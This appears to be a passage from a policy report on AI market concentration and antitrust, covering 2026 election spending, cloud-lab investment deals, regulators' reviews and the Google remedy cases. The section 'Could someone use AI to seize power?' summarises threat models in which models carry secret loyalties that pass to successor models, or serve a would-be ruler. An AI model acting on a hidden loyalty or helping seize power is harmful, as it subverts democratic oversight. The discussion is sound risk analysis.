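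Another argument for acting on market structure is that governments can do it early. When a technology is new, governments know too little about it to regulate it well, and by the time they know more, its makers may be powerful enough to stop them. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that governments needn't wait to act on market structure, because the AI industry's basic structure is fairly stable even though the technology changes quickly. Their claim has held up well for chips and cloud computing but poorly for models, where GPT-4's clear lead disappeared within about a year.

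### Too few suppliers in a crisis

Concentration also leaves a country exposed when a supplier fails. Narechania and Sitaraman's main example is TSMC. A war over Taiwan, or a natural disaster there, could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. A cyberattack on a large cloud company could also stop dozens of AI applications at once, and customers could not easily switch providers because their systems are not interchangeable.

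They apply the same reasoning to defence, where a flaw in the only available model could be deadly. A government with only one or two possible suppliers would also pay more, and the suppliers might neglect military needs that earned little profit.

The right remedy depends on where the bottleneck is. An American court could split OpenAI without making the chip supply safer, and it could hardly break up TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Narechania and Sitaraman instead support government investment in new chip factories, provided the money doesn't further entrench the dominant firms. Splitting a cloud company would add little resilience if both successors kept using the same data centres and software.

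### What did AI money buy in the 2026 elections?

Narechania and Sitaraman expect an AI oligopoly to turn economic power into political power through company lobbying and the fortunes of executives and investors. Antitrust law does little about this directly. Companies may lobby, and a doctrine from two 1960s Supreme Court cases generally allows even competitors to lobby together for a law that would hurt their rivals. A break-up could at most reduce the money and influence behind the lobbying.

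The 2026 elections are the first real test of how much influence AI money has. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

Most of the money came through two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

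Donors gave Leading the Future $125 million and Public First Action $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which draws on federal filings. Those totals overstate what was available for campaigns, because Anthropic barred a nonprofit in the Public First network from using the company's donations for elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

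The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina's Senate race in November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

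These defeats show that AI money doesn't guarantee election wins, but it may still have influence. Leading the Future also claimed victories in primaries in North Carolina, Texas, Illinois and Georgia, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, though some of those candidates might have won without its help. The money could also have influence that election results don't reveal, such as when a politician drops an AI bill to avoid an $8 million advertising campaign.

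Lobbying costs far less. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The headline's larger total of $7.5 million comes from a watchdog group, and the companies' accounting methods differ. All three set records, but Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

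Among other things, OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly cautions that lobbying spending doesn't prove that a company got what it wanted.

A break-up would not take away the fortunes behind this influence. If a court split OpenAI, its shareholders would normally own shares in both halves, and Andreessen and Horowitz could still give $25 million each to a campaign group.

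The best political argument for having several labs is that they don't always want the same thing. OpenAI's president and Anthropic supported opposite sides in 2026, which might not have happened if the two labs had been one company. But rival labs can still unite around shared interests. Public investment in data centres, for example, could benefit every lab. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Kak told the Financial Times the industry lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support.

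### Could someone use AI to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country, even an established democracy. People who attempt a coup have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others, many of whom could refuse. If AI could do those jobs, they would need far fewer people.

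The essay describes three main dangers. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only one person. Someone at a lab could give its models a secret loyalty, which the government and armed forces would adopt along with the models. Those models might also pass the loyalty on to later models they help build. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

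Rival labs of similar strength would help most against a group that tried to keep the best models for itself. If another lab had an equally good model, the government could use it to detect the plot and defend its networks. Rivals would also help against secret loyalties if the armed forces bought models from several labs, because a traitor in one lab could not control them all. Splitting a lab would provide less protection than independent rivals, because both halves would inherit any loyalty already hidden in the lab's model.

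Having more AI firms would do less to stop a head of state who wanted obedient AI systems. That leader would need only one cooperative lab, and one may be easier to find among eight than among two. If labs competed for government contracts, the one that raised the fewest objections could even have an advantage. Laws that limit what officials may ask AI to do would protect against this more directly.

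A break-up also gives more people control of a dangerous capability. Suppose the head of each lab has an independent 1 percent chance of attempting to seize power. With a single lab, an attempt might succeed 60 percent of the time, so the risk of a successful seizure is 0.6 percent. With four labs, the chance that at least one leader tries is 3.9 percent. Four labs are therefore safer only if the presence of rivals cuts an attempt's chance of success below about 15 percent.

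Such a large reduction seems plausible to me if the labs are nearly equal, because anyone seizing power has to overcome everyone else. Someone can spread a pathogen without doing that, so more labs mostly mean more chances for that kind of disaster. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues for more competition but concedes that having many labs may make loss of control and model theft more likely.

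Antitrust law on monopolies applies to power in a market and was not designed to address other kinds of power, such as the ability to disable an electricity grid. Breaking up an AI firm might make a coup harder, but a court would have to order the break-up for some other reason.

### Would the government gain the power that the firms lost?

Breaking up a lab could move power to the government instead of spreading it. An administration could threaten to break up a lab that refused its demands, and the smaller labs left after a breakup might find it harder to refuse. The Commerce Department's order to suspend Fable 5 shows how much influence the government already has over individual labs.

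An American antitrust case goes through the courts, where the government needs evidence and the company can appeal. But Narechania and Sitaraman want to rely less on courts, which they consider slow and inexpert. They argue that agencies know more about technology and are more democratic because the public can take part in making their rules. That is a good argument for having agencies regulate the price of cloud computing, but it is less convincing if the worry is that a president will use agencies to control the labs, since judges are more independent of the president.

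Sitaraman also supports publicly owned cloud computing so that the government does not depend on a few companies, but a public cloud would also give a head of state more computing power to misuse. This risk would be smaller if universities and state governments helped run the cloud than if the White House alone controlled it.

### Does America need giants to compete with China?

According to the national-champion argument, a country should protect its largest companies because only they can compete with foreign giants. In AI, that means leaving American labs and cloud companies intact so they can stay ahead of China. The argument has some force, since a frontier lab needs huge amounts of computing power.

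Gan's model implies that each half of a split lab would do research more slowly than the original. At that speed, each half would after a year be about three and a half months behind where the original lab would have been. That is nearly all of the four-month lead over the best open-weight models, several of which are Chinese. The other American labs could preserve the country's lead if a court split only one lab, but much of the lead could disappear if it split all of them, unless the successors bought more chips or tried better ideas.

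Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, replies that competition drives innovation over the long run. On this view, America leads because its labs have had to compete with one another, not because the government protected a national champion. History partly supports this. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, but OpenAI, then a much smaller company, released ChatGPT first and pushed Google to respond. DeepSeek later surprised both companies with far fewer resources. But OpenAI's success also depended partly on a large incumbent, Microsoft, which invested billions of dollars in it.

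Evidence from older industries doesn't settle the matter either. Frazier points out that in the 1880s Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, charged 38 cents to send ten words, while sending twenty words in England cost 25 cents. He credits competition in Europe for the lower price. But the British Post Office had run the country's inland telegraphs as a state monopoly since 1870, so the comparison is a better argument for public ownership than for competition.

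Sitaraman's reply is also a problem for anyone who wants antitrust law to slow the AI race. If competition made American labs innovate faster, more of it could speed up the development of dangerous models too. People who worry mainly about monopoly may be more willing to accept that risk than people who worry mainly about accidents.

### Would the successors grow back?

Narechania and Sitaraman think that high costs and other barriers to entry push the AI industry towards concentration. If they are right, one of the companies created by a breakup might eventually outgrow the rest. The government could use the Clayton Act to stop these companies from merging, but antitrust law would not stop one of them from winning the others' customers with a better model.

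Their solution is to keep rules that limit what a dominant company can do with its position. A cloud company that had to serve all labs on equal terms would have less power over them, even if it had no serious competitor. This approach works reasonably well for market power, because a regulator can compare prices and contracts. It would work much less well for coercive power, because a regulator may not learn that a lab has misused its best model until it is too late.

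If Goldstein and Salib are right that followers can catch up cheaply, a break-up is more likely to last, because new and existing rivals would keep any one successor from dominating. But those rivals would already limit the original lab's market power, which would weaken the case for breaking it up.

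## What do cloud and chip companies' stakes in AI labs change?

A court that split up OpenAI or Anthropic would divide a company partly owned by its suppliers. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI and rents computing power to it, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic. In a cloud–lab partnership like these, a cloud company gives a lab money or computing power in return for equity, revenue, access to the lab's models or a promise to buy cloud services.

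### How the money circulates

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, which promises to spend $8 billion of it on computing power from the investor. If that computing power costs the investor $5 billion to provide, it makes a $3 billion profit. Its shares in the lab have then cost it a net $7 billion, which is the most it can lose if the lab fails.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the best inside view of these deals. The agency's technology staff studied the five companies' answers to its January 2024 questions, with information up to September 2024. The cloud companies had received significant equity and some rights to a share of revenue. In some cases they also had exclusive or preferential treatment, the right to be consulted, or potential influence through board seats.

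The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, where they got computing power at a discount. The cloud companies could access the labs' intellectual property, finances and data on how their models performed. The partners also planned to design chips together.

The staff had three concerns, all about competition rather than accidents or misuse. A cloud company might limit the computing power it sells to other labs. Contracts and technical barriers might make it hard for a lab to change suppliers. A cloud company might also use a lab's confidential information to build a competing model.

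The FTC staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. They anonymised some of the information, so readers can't always tell which company had which rights. Two commissioners supported publication but objected to the section on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because the study was too quick and narrow to support broad predictions. That criticism was fair, but Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, also wanted the agency to stop big technology firms from using control of AI developers to blunt competition.

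### The terms in 2026

The deals have grown a great deal since that study. The FTC staff listed public investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, gives much larger figures for Amazon and Google. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent.

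| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested so far | Over $13 billion | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| May still invest | – | Up to $15 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Stake | About 27% | About 9%, plus notes convertible into another 11% | At least 6.6% |
| Lab's promised cloud spending | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | At least $110 billion by 2036 | At least $114.5 billion by 2033 |

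Anthropic has promised Amazon more than three times as much money as Amazon may invest in it in total. The contracts limit Amazon to 12 percent of Anthropic and Google to 14.99 percent, but each investor can waive its own limit, so the limits offer little protection.

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023. The companies ended that exclusivity in January 2025 but kept other parts of the agreement (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership*, 2026). Amazon then made a $50 billion deal with OpenAI, and Microsoft reportedly considered suing both companies for infringing its remaining rights (Quartz, 2026).

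An amended agreement settled the matter in April 2026. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, although they still appear first on Microsoft's unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products is no longer exclusive but runs until 2032. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

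Anthropic has several suppliers but depends heavily on all of them. It said when announcing its April 2026 deal with Amazon that it was using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The cloud companies also resell its Claude models for a fee, and these sales brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these partners can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. FTC staff had raised much the same concern almost two years earlier.

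### Why did merger control rarely apply?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five AI deals and decided that four were outside its merger powers. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another, or moves up from influence to control. In 2024, the target also had to have UK sales above £70 million, or the deal had to give the two companies a combined share of at least 25 percent of some UK market.

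| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024, outside | A small investment gave no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024, cleared | Hiring the team counted as a merger, but did little harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, outside | Anthropic was too small in the UK |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, outside | Google had no material influence |
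| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, outside | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not moved up to control |

The CMA never reached the question of harm for the four deals outside its powers, so these decisions do not show that the partnerships were harmless. Anthropic might also meet the size test today. The sales threshold is now £100 million, or very roughly $130 million, and Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion. Anthropic would meet the threshold if about 3 percent of that came from British customers. The CMA could then more easily review a new investment that gave Amazon more influence.

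In June 2024, the European Commission similarly found that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, but it kept asking about exclusivity clauses. In November 2025, it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, and it aimed to finish them in about a year.

Regulators have since paid more attention to how the cloud companies behave than to their stakes in AI labs. In October 2026 the CMA told Amazon and Microsoft to do more to help customers switch clouds, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA also proposed a designation for Microsoft that could let the regulator intervene in how the company bundles its Copilot assistant with Excel and Teams.

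American law can reach partial stakes more easily, but it has changed little so far. The FTC has reportedly been examining Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses since late 2024. Sharma welcomed this in July 2026 as a step in the right direction, but it was still an investigation rather than a lawsuit. Keith (2026) explains in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency's newer inquiry into the labs concerns risks to consumers rather than the partnerships.

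ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that it harmed OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* (Dreid, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the users' antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the dispute to arbitration.

### Do shared investors slow the race?

Several companies now have stakes in labs that compete with each other. Amazon and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Quartz (2026). AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that such stakes align the interests of rival labs without any agreement between them.

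In theory, shared investors could make AI labs race less intensely. Suppose an investor owns a share a of one lab and b of another, and a faster project at the first lab moves an expected $50 billion to it from the second. The investor gains only (a − b) × $50 billion, which is zero if the shares are equal.

But cloud companies also profit from selling the computing power that labs use in a race. Suppose the first lab spends $20 billion on the faster project, all of it with the investor's cloud business, which keeps 30 percent as profit.

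| Investor | Gain from the contest | Share of the lab's cost | Cloud profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with 10% of the faster lab | $5 billion | –$2 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| Cloud company with 10% of each lab | $0 | –$2 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| Fund with 10% of each lab and no cloud | $0 | –$2 billion | $0 | –$2 billion |

The second stake makes speed less profitable for the cloud company, but speed is still the better choice financially. Only the fund would prefer the slower project. However, a cloud company has more to lose in a disaster than most investors. If a catastrophe would destroy $2 trillion of its value, the $4 billion gain is not worth raising the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. This could make the company more cautious if it takes such risks seriously.

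Investors also need some influence over a lab to slow it down. Microsoft had some in November 2023, when its executives discussed who should sit on OpenAI's board after the directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Amazon and Google probably have less influence over Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains that the founders will direct a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, while an independent body elects most of the board.

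So far there is little sign that stakes have made the investors compete less. The Next Web reported that in April 2026 Google was preparing to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic while its own "strike team" tried to catch up with Claude at coding. A stake in a rival may simply be insurance against losing to it. Sharma quotes an email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that his "worst case scenario" was OpenAI leaving Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's.

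There is much better evidence that the partnerships fuel the race by supplying money and chips. They also make a long slowdown expensive, because Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not it uses it. Spread evenly, its commitments to Amazon and Google come to about $27 billion a year, nearly three-fifths of its annual revenue at the spring 2026 rate. A lab with such bills could easily afford to pause for a few weeks, but if it stopped improving its models for two years and customers left, it would still owe the money.

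### Can a supplier hold back a reckless lab?

The case for keeping suppliers separate from labs is that an independent supplier can refuse to serve a lab. *Horizontal and vertical integration* describes a hypothetical supply chain of five companies, each the only one at its stage: chipmaking, operating systems, data collection, model training and fine-tuning. Any of the five could slow AI development if it became alarmed, though probably none could stop development completely.

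The argument depends on there being no competition at any stage. If each of the five companies had an independent 50 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous project, the chance that at least one did would be 97 percent. But if a lab could buy from any of four competing clouds, all four would have to refuse to serve it, and at the same odds the chance of that is only 6 percent.

Frontier labs are closer to the second situation. OpenAI can use Amazon as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. A supplier's refusal would still hurt. Anthropic's prospectus says that moving its work to another provider would be "costly, time-consuming". But under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a lab that lost 40 percent of its computing power could still do research at about 77 percent of its earlier speed. TSMC could put more pressure on labs, since Nvidia, Google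 and Amazon all need it to make their chips, but it would have trouble punishing one lab without hurting many others.

Owning a stake in an AI lab makes a supplier better informed about the lab but less willing to act against it. A cloud company with consultation rights may learn about a dangerous model early, while a supplier with no stake may see only that its computers are busy. However, Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would damage its own investment and lose a customer worth at least $110 billion. It would lose the customer even if it owned no stake, so separate ownership removes only part of the conflict of interest.

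Contracts can also let a supplier with safety concerns stop serving a lab. SpaceX rents Anthropic a data centre in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which relies on CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. However, SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether SpaceX ended the deal for safety or commercial reasons.

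An integrated company, one with its own data centres, can stop without anyone's permission. Google could halt a training run, use the chips for its search engine and rely on advertising revenue in the meantime. Meta's delay of its Muse model shows that such companies sometimes hold back. But if the managers of such a company want to continue, no outside cloud company can object.

The safety grades from the Future of Life Institute fit the case for separate suppliers slightly better. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power, scored higher than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which belong to companies with their own data centres. But five companies are too few to establish a pattern, and nothing suggests that Amazon or Microsoft made the two higher-scoring labs careful. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for example, were its own decision.

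### Cursor and Hugging Face

Ownership can change which companies do business with each other. In 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that runs on models from several labs. Cursor was a customer of OpenAI, which competes with SpaceX, and OpenAI announced a plan to end Cursor's access to its models. Similarly, in June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

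Labs can refuse a customer, and American law usually lets them. But OpenAI refused Cursor after its owner changed, not because Cursor had done anything dangerous. The refusal might not incidentally improve safety either, because Cursor can still offer other models, and its new owner has a strong incentive to promote those from xAI, which got an F from the Future of Life Institute.

Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which should close in the first half of 2027, would combine the largest maker of AI chips with the main website for sharing open-weight models. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the Justice Department is asking if Nvidia would gain control of a main channel through which AI reaches its users. Nvidia could, for example, make models that run best on its own chips easier to find. Asianet Newsable's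 *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep the site open to other companies' chips, clouds and models.

The officials are also looking at Nvidia's power over its customers. They have explored whether it offered more AI chips to those who also bought its networking equipment, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers*. A company that can ration chips for commercial reasons could in principle ration them for safety, but an antitrust case over commercial rationing would make it wary of trying. Investigations often end without a lawsuit, and this one may too.

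Who owns Hugging Face matters for safety in two ways. First, the owner could refuse to host a dangerous model, although developers could post it elsewhere. Nvidia, however, gains when more people download models that need its chips. Second, an independent company has good reason to publicise an attack like the one in July and demand changes, whereas a subsidiary of Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI and sells it chips, might prefer to settle the matter quietly.

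### What would selling the stakes achieve?

Forcing Amazon to sell its shares in Anthropic would hardly slow the AI race at first, because other investors would buy them and Anthropic would keep the money it had already received. Stopping such investments in 2019 or 2023 would probably have slowed the race more, because the money helped OpenAI and Anthropic grow into rivals of Google. A ban on new investments today might add competitors, since Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models and could spend the money on those instead.

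Unwinding the stakes would do more to reduce the investors' power. An investor with no shares and no consultation rights would have less say in a lab's decisions, less access to its secrets, and less reason to favour it over other labs when chips were scarce. But the contracts for computing power would remain, and they may give the cloud companies more influence than the shares do. For example, selling Amazon's shares in Anthropic would have little effect on Anthropic's promise to spend $110 billion with Amazon.

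Sharma argues that unwinding the holdings would also protect the economy, because one company's failure could otherwise spread to its investors and suppliers. This spread also matters for safety if a lab facing bankruptcy takes the kind of gamble that Hellmann and colleagues describe in banks. But a forced sale during a slump could lower a lab's value just when it needed to raise money.

Anthropic could pay for safety work without Amazon and Google. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. It spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. If 5 percent of that went to safety research, as Gan's model assumes, the cost would be about $450 million, or 0.3 percent of its cash and short-term investments. Its planned stock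 market listing could raise as much as $100 billion more, while Amazon and Google together may still invest up to $35 billion.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that the company is not willing to slow down alone. New shareholders might push for faster growth than Amazon does.

Other labs would find it harder to unwind these stakes. OpenAI's losses have grown while Anthropic's have shrunk, so OpenAI has a greater need for investors who accept years of heavy spending. A start-up with no revenue would lose the investors best placed to supply scarce chips. It could then sell itself to one of the cloud companies, which would replace a partial stake with full ownership unless merger law stopped the sale.

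## Would a break-up or rules of conduct work better on a frontier lab?

Selling a stake is a mild structural remedy. A court could go further and split a lab in two, or it could settle for conduct remedies. American judges have become wary of break-ups. The last break-up to reshape a giant technology company began in 1982, and courts have since overturned or refused three others.

### AT&T and Microsoft

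AT&T once owned most of America's local telephone networks, the main long-distance service and the factories that made the equipment. In 1974 the Justice Department sued, arguing that AT&T used its local monopolies to hold back rivals such as MCI, which needed local lines to complete long-distance calls. Regulators had tried for years to make AT&T connect its rivals fairly. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, which became seven independent regional firms in 1984.

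The AT&T break-up was easier than most because the company consented to it and the local companies already had their own networks, staff and territories. It also worked fairly well, with AT&T's share of the long-distance market falling from about 90 percent in 1984 to around half by the mid-1990s. But the regional firms were still local monopolies, so the settlement required them to give every long-distance company equal access and kept them out of several other businesses. Judge Harold Greene supervised these rules until Congress replaced them in 1996.

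In June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for its other software. A year later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but threw out the break-up. Jackson had held no proper hearing on remedies and had talked to reporters about the case. The appeals court also wanted clearer evidence of a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a break-up. It added that courts rarely split companies that did not grow through mergers, partly because doing so is hard.

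The government then settled for conduct rules. Microsoft had to disclose technical information so that rivals' software could work with Windows, and a technical committee checked whether it complied. The rules were supposed to last five years but ran until 2011, partly because Microsoft was slow to produce usable documentation.

### Two judges leave Google whole

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the Justice Department and the states asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser immediately, and its Android operating system if competition had not improved after five years. They also wanted to ban nearly all payments for default placement and make Google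 share data with rivals. Google offered little more than a three-year ban on exclusive contracts.

Mehta refused both sales in September 2025. Google may still pay to be the default, but it may not make payment conditional on a partner excluding rivals, and no default deal may last more than a year. For six years it must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data, and supply them with search results while they build their own systems.

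The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) identifies four reasons for letting Google keep Chrome. First, the plaintiffs had not shown that conduct remedies would fail. Second, Google owed much of its success to lawful advantages such as better search results, so the case did not meet the D.C. Circuit's causal test. Third, the illegal contracts did not cover the default setting in Chrome, and most of Chrome's users live outside the United States. Fourth, Chrome depends so heavily on Google's infrastructure that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". The benefit also looked modest, since the plaintiffs' own economist expected the sale to shift only about 7 percent of the market to rivals.

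Google's advertising business seemed a better candidate for a break-up. Judge Leonie Brinkema had found in April 2025 that Google illegally acquired and maintained its monopolies there. Google had tied together DFP, the software that websites use to manage their advertising space, and AdX, an exchange that auctions the space. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that picks DFP's winning ads, and sell the rest of DFP if necessary.

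On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three proposals. The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that Google must instead end the tie, give rival software real-time bids from AdX, and let publishers take their data to competitors. A monitor with access to Google's source code will check compliance for six years; the government wanted 15.

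Brinkema applied the same causal test as Mehta and reached the same answer. She noted that nobody had identified a viable buyer for AdX, which is entangled with more than 100 million lines of Google's code. Comparable migrations had taken five to eight years, whereas Google could adopt the conduct rules within 15 months. In her view, distrust of Google was not enough to justify a break-up, because courts presume that companies obey their orders and can punish those that don't.

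That presumption is the weakest part of her reasoning. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs had evidence that Google invented a new way to favour itself whenever it dropped an old one, and that it had violated remedies in other countries. The Department of Justice warned that conduct rules would amount to "competition-by-decree", with Google constantly acting against its incentives. The department's lawyers also argued that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect, according to *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (Boston 25 News).

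The government may have lost partly because it did not prepare well enough. The Princeton lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar told Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, that enforcers had failed to gather the engineering evidence to answer Google's claim that separation was nearly impossible. He asked why separation would take so long if Gemini was as good at rewriting code as Google's advertising suggested. The question is fair, but it would be risky to test Gemini's ability on a system that handles 55 million requests a second.

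### What did AI have to do with it?

Generative AI hardly came up in the first search trial, but it was central to the hearing on remedies. The plaintiffs feared that Google would extend its dominance from search to chatbots. Google replied that the AI market was highly competitive and that more restrictions would handicap the company.

Mehta gave each side part of what it wanted. An Apple executive had testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Mehta treated chatbots as a potential threat to Google's search monopoly, so he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini and let AI companies qualify for Google's data. But he refused to stop Google from promoting Gemini through its other products, because Meta, Microsoft and xAI promote their own models the same way.

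The antitrust case over Google's search business may help OpenAI improve ChatGPT. Google has appealed and, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), wants generative AI companies excluded from access to its data, arguing that they are already succeeding without it. The D.C. Circuit will hear arguments in January 2027.

AI was also one reason Google kept AdX. Montoya reports that Brinkema thought AI could disrupt display advertising and counted this against a forced sale. According to Digiday, she had said at trial that nobody could say with confidence what the market would look like in three to five years.

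A frontier lab could use most of these arguments. Its market changes even faster than the advertising market, its systems are tightly integrated, and it could say that it leads because its models are better. An American court would probably be even less willing to break up a frontier lab than to break up Google, unless the lab had grown through illegal mergers.

### How well do remedies work?

The best evidence on forced sales comes from mergers, where the government often lets a deal go ahead if the companies sell part of the combined business. In 2017 the FTC published a review of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012. Of the 50 orders it examined most closely, more than 80 percent maintained or restored competition. The remedy succeeded every time the companies sold an entire ongoing business, and about 70 percent of the time when they sold only selected assets.

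This counts against splitting a lab, because a court would have to assemble at least one of the halves from selected assets. The review may also be slightly too favorable, since the FTC was evaluating its own work.

In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), the economist John Kwoka collected studies of what happened to prices after American mergers. Prices tended to rise even when the government had imposed a remedy, and they rose more after conduct remedies than after forced sales. Michael Vita and David Osinski, two FTC economists, replied that his sample was too small and unrepresentative to support such broad conclusions. The comparison of conduct remedies with forced sales is also weakened because agencies don't choose remedies at random. They may use conduct rules when nothing can easily be sold.

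Conduct rules can be slow to start working. Mehta's order took effect on 3 February 2026, but MacRumors reported on 22 May that Google had not yet had to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified. Mehta had expected the preparations to take a year, so the delay wasn't a failure, but a year is a long time in AI. European rules have had similar trouble. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) says that 56 formal interoperability requests involving one mobile platform had produced no working technical solution.

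### Safety conditions in antitrust orders

Antitrust orders have sometimes protected more than competition. When AT&T broke up, the Defense Department worried about losing the single national telephone network. The settlement therefore required the regional companies to set up a central point of contact for national security and emergencies.

The Google search case set conditions on data sharing that would suit AI even better. Under the definition in Mehta's opinion, a competitor that wants Google's data has to meet security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) also forbids recipients to pass the data on without permission, and it exempts Google's fully trained language models from the user-data disclosures.

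The judgment's five-person technical committee has many of the powers that Amodei wants for embedded evaluators. Its members can interview staff, inspect documents, and examine Google's systems and source code. Google pays for the committee but chooses only one member. The Justice Department and a group of states choose one each, and those three pick the other two. This avoids much of the conflict of interest that arises when a lab hires its own auditor.

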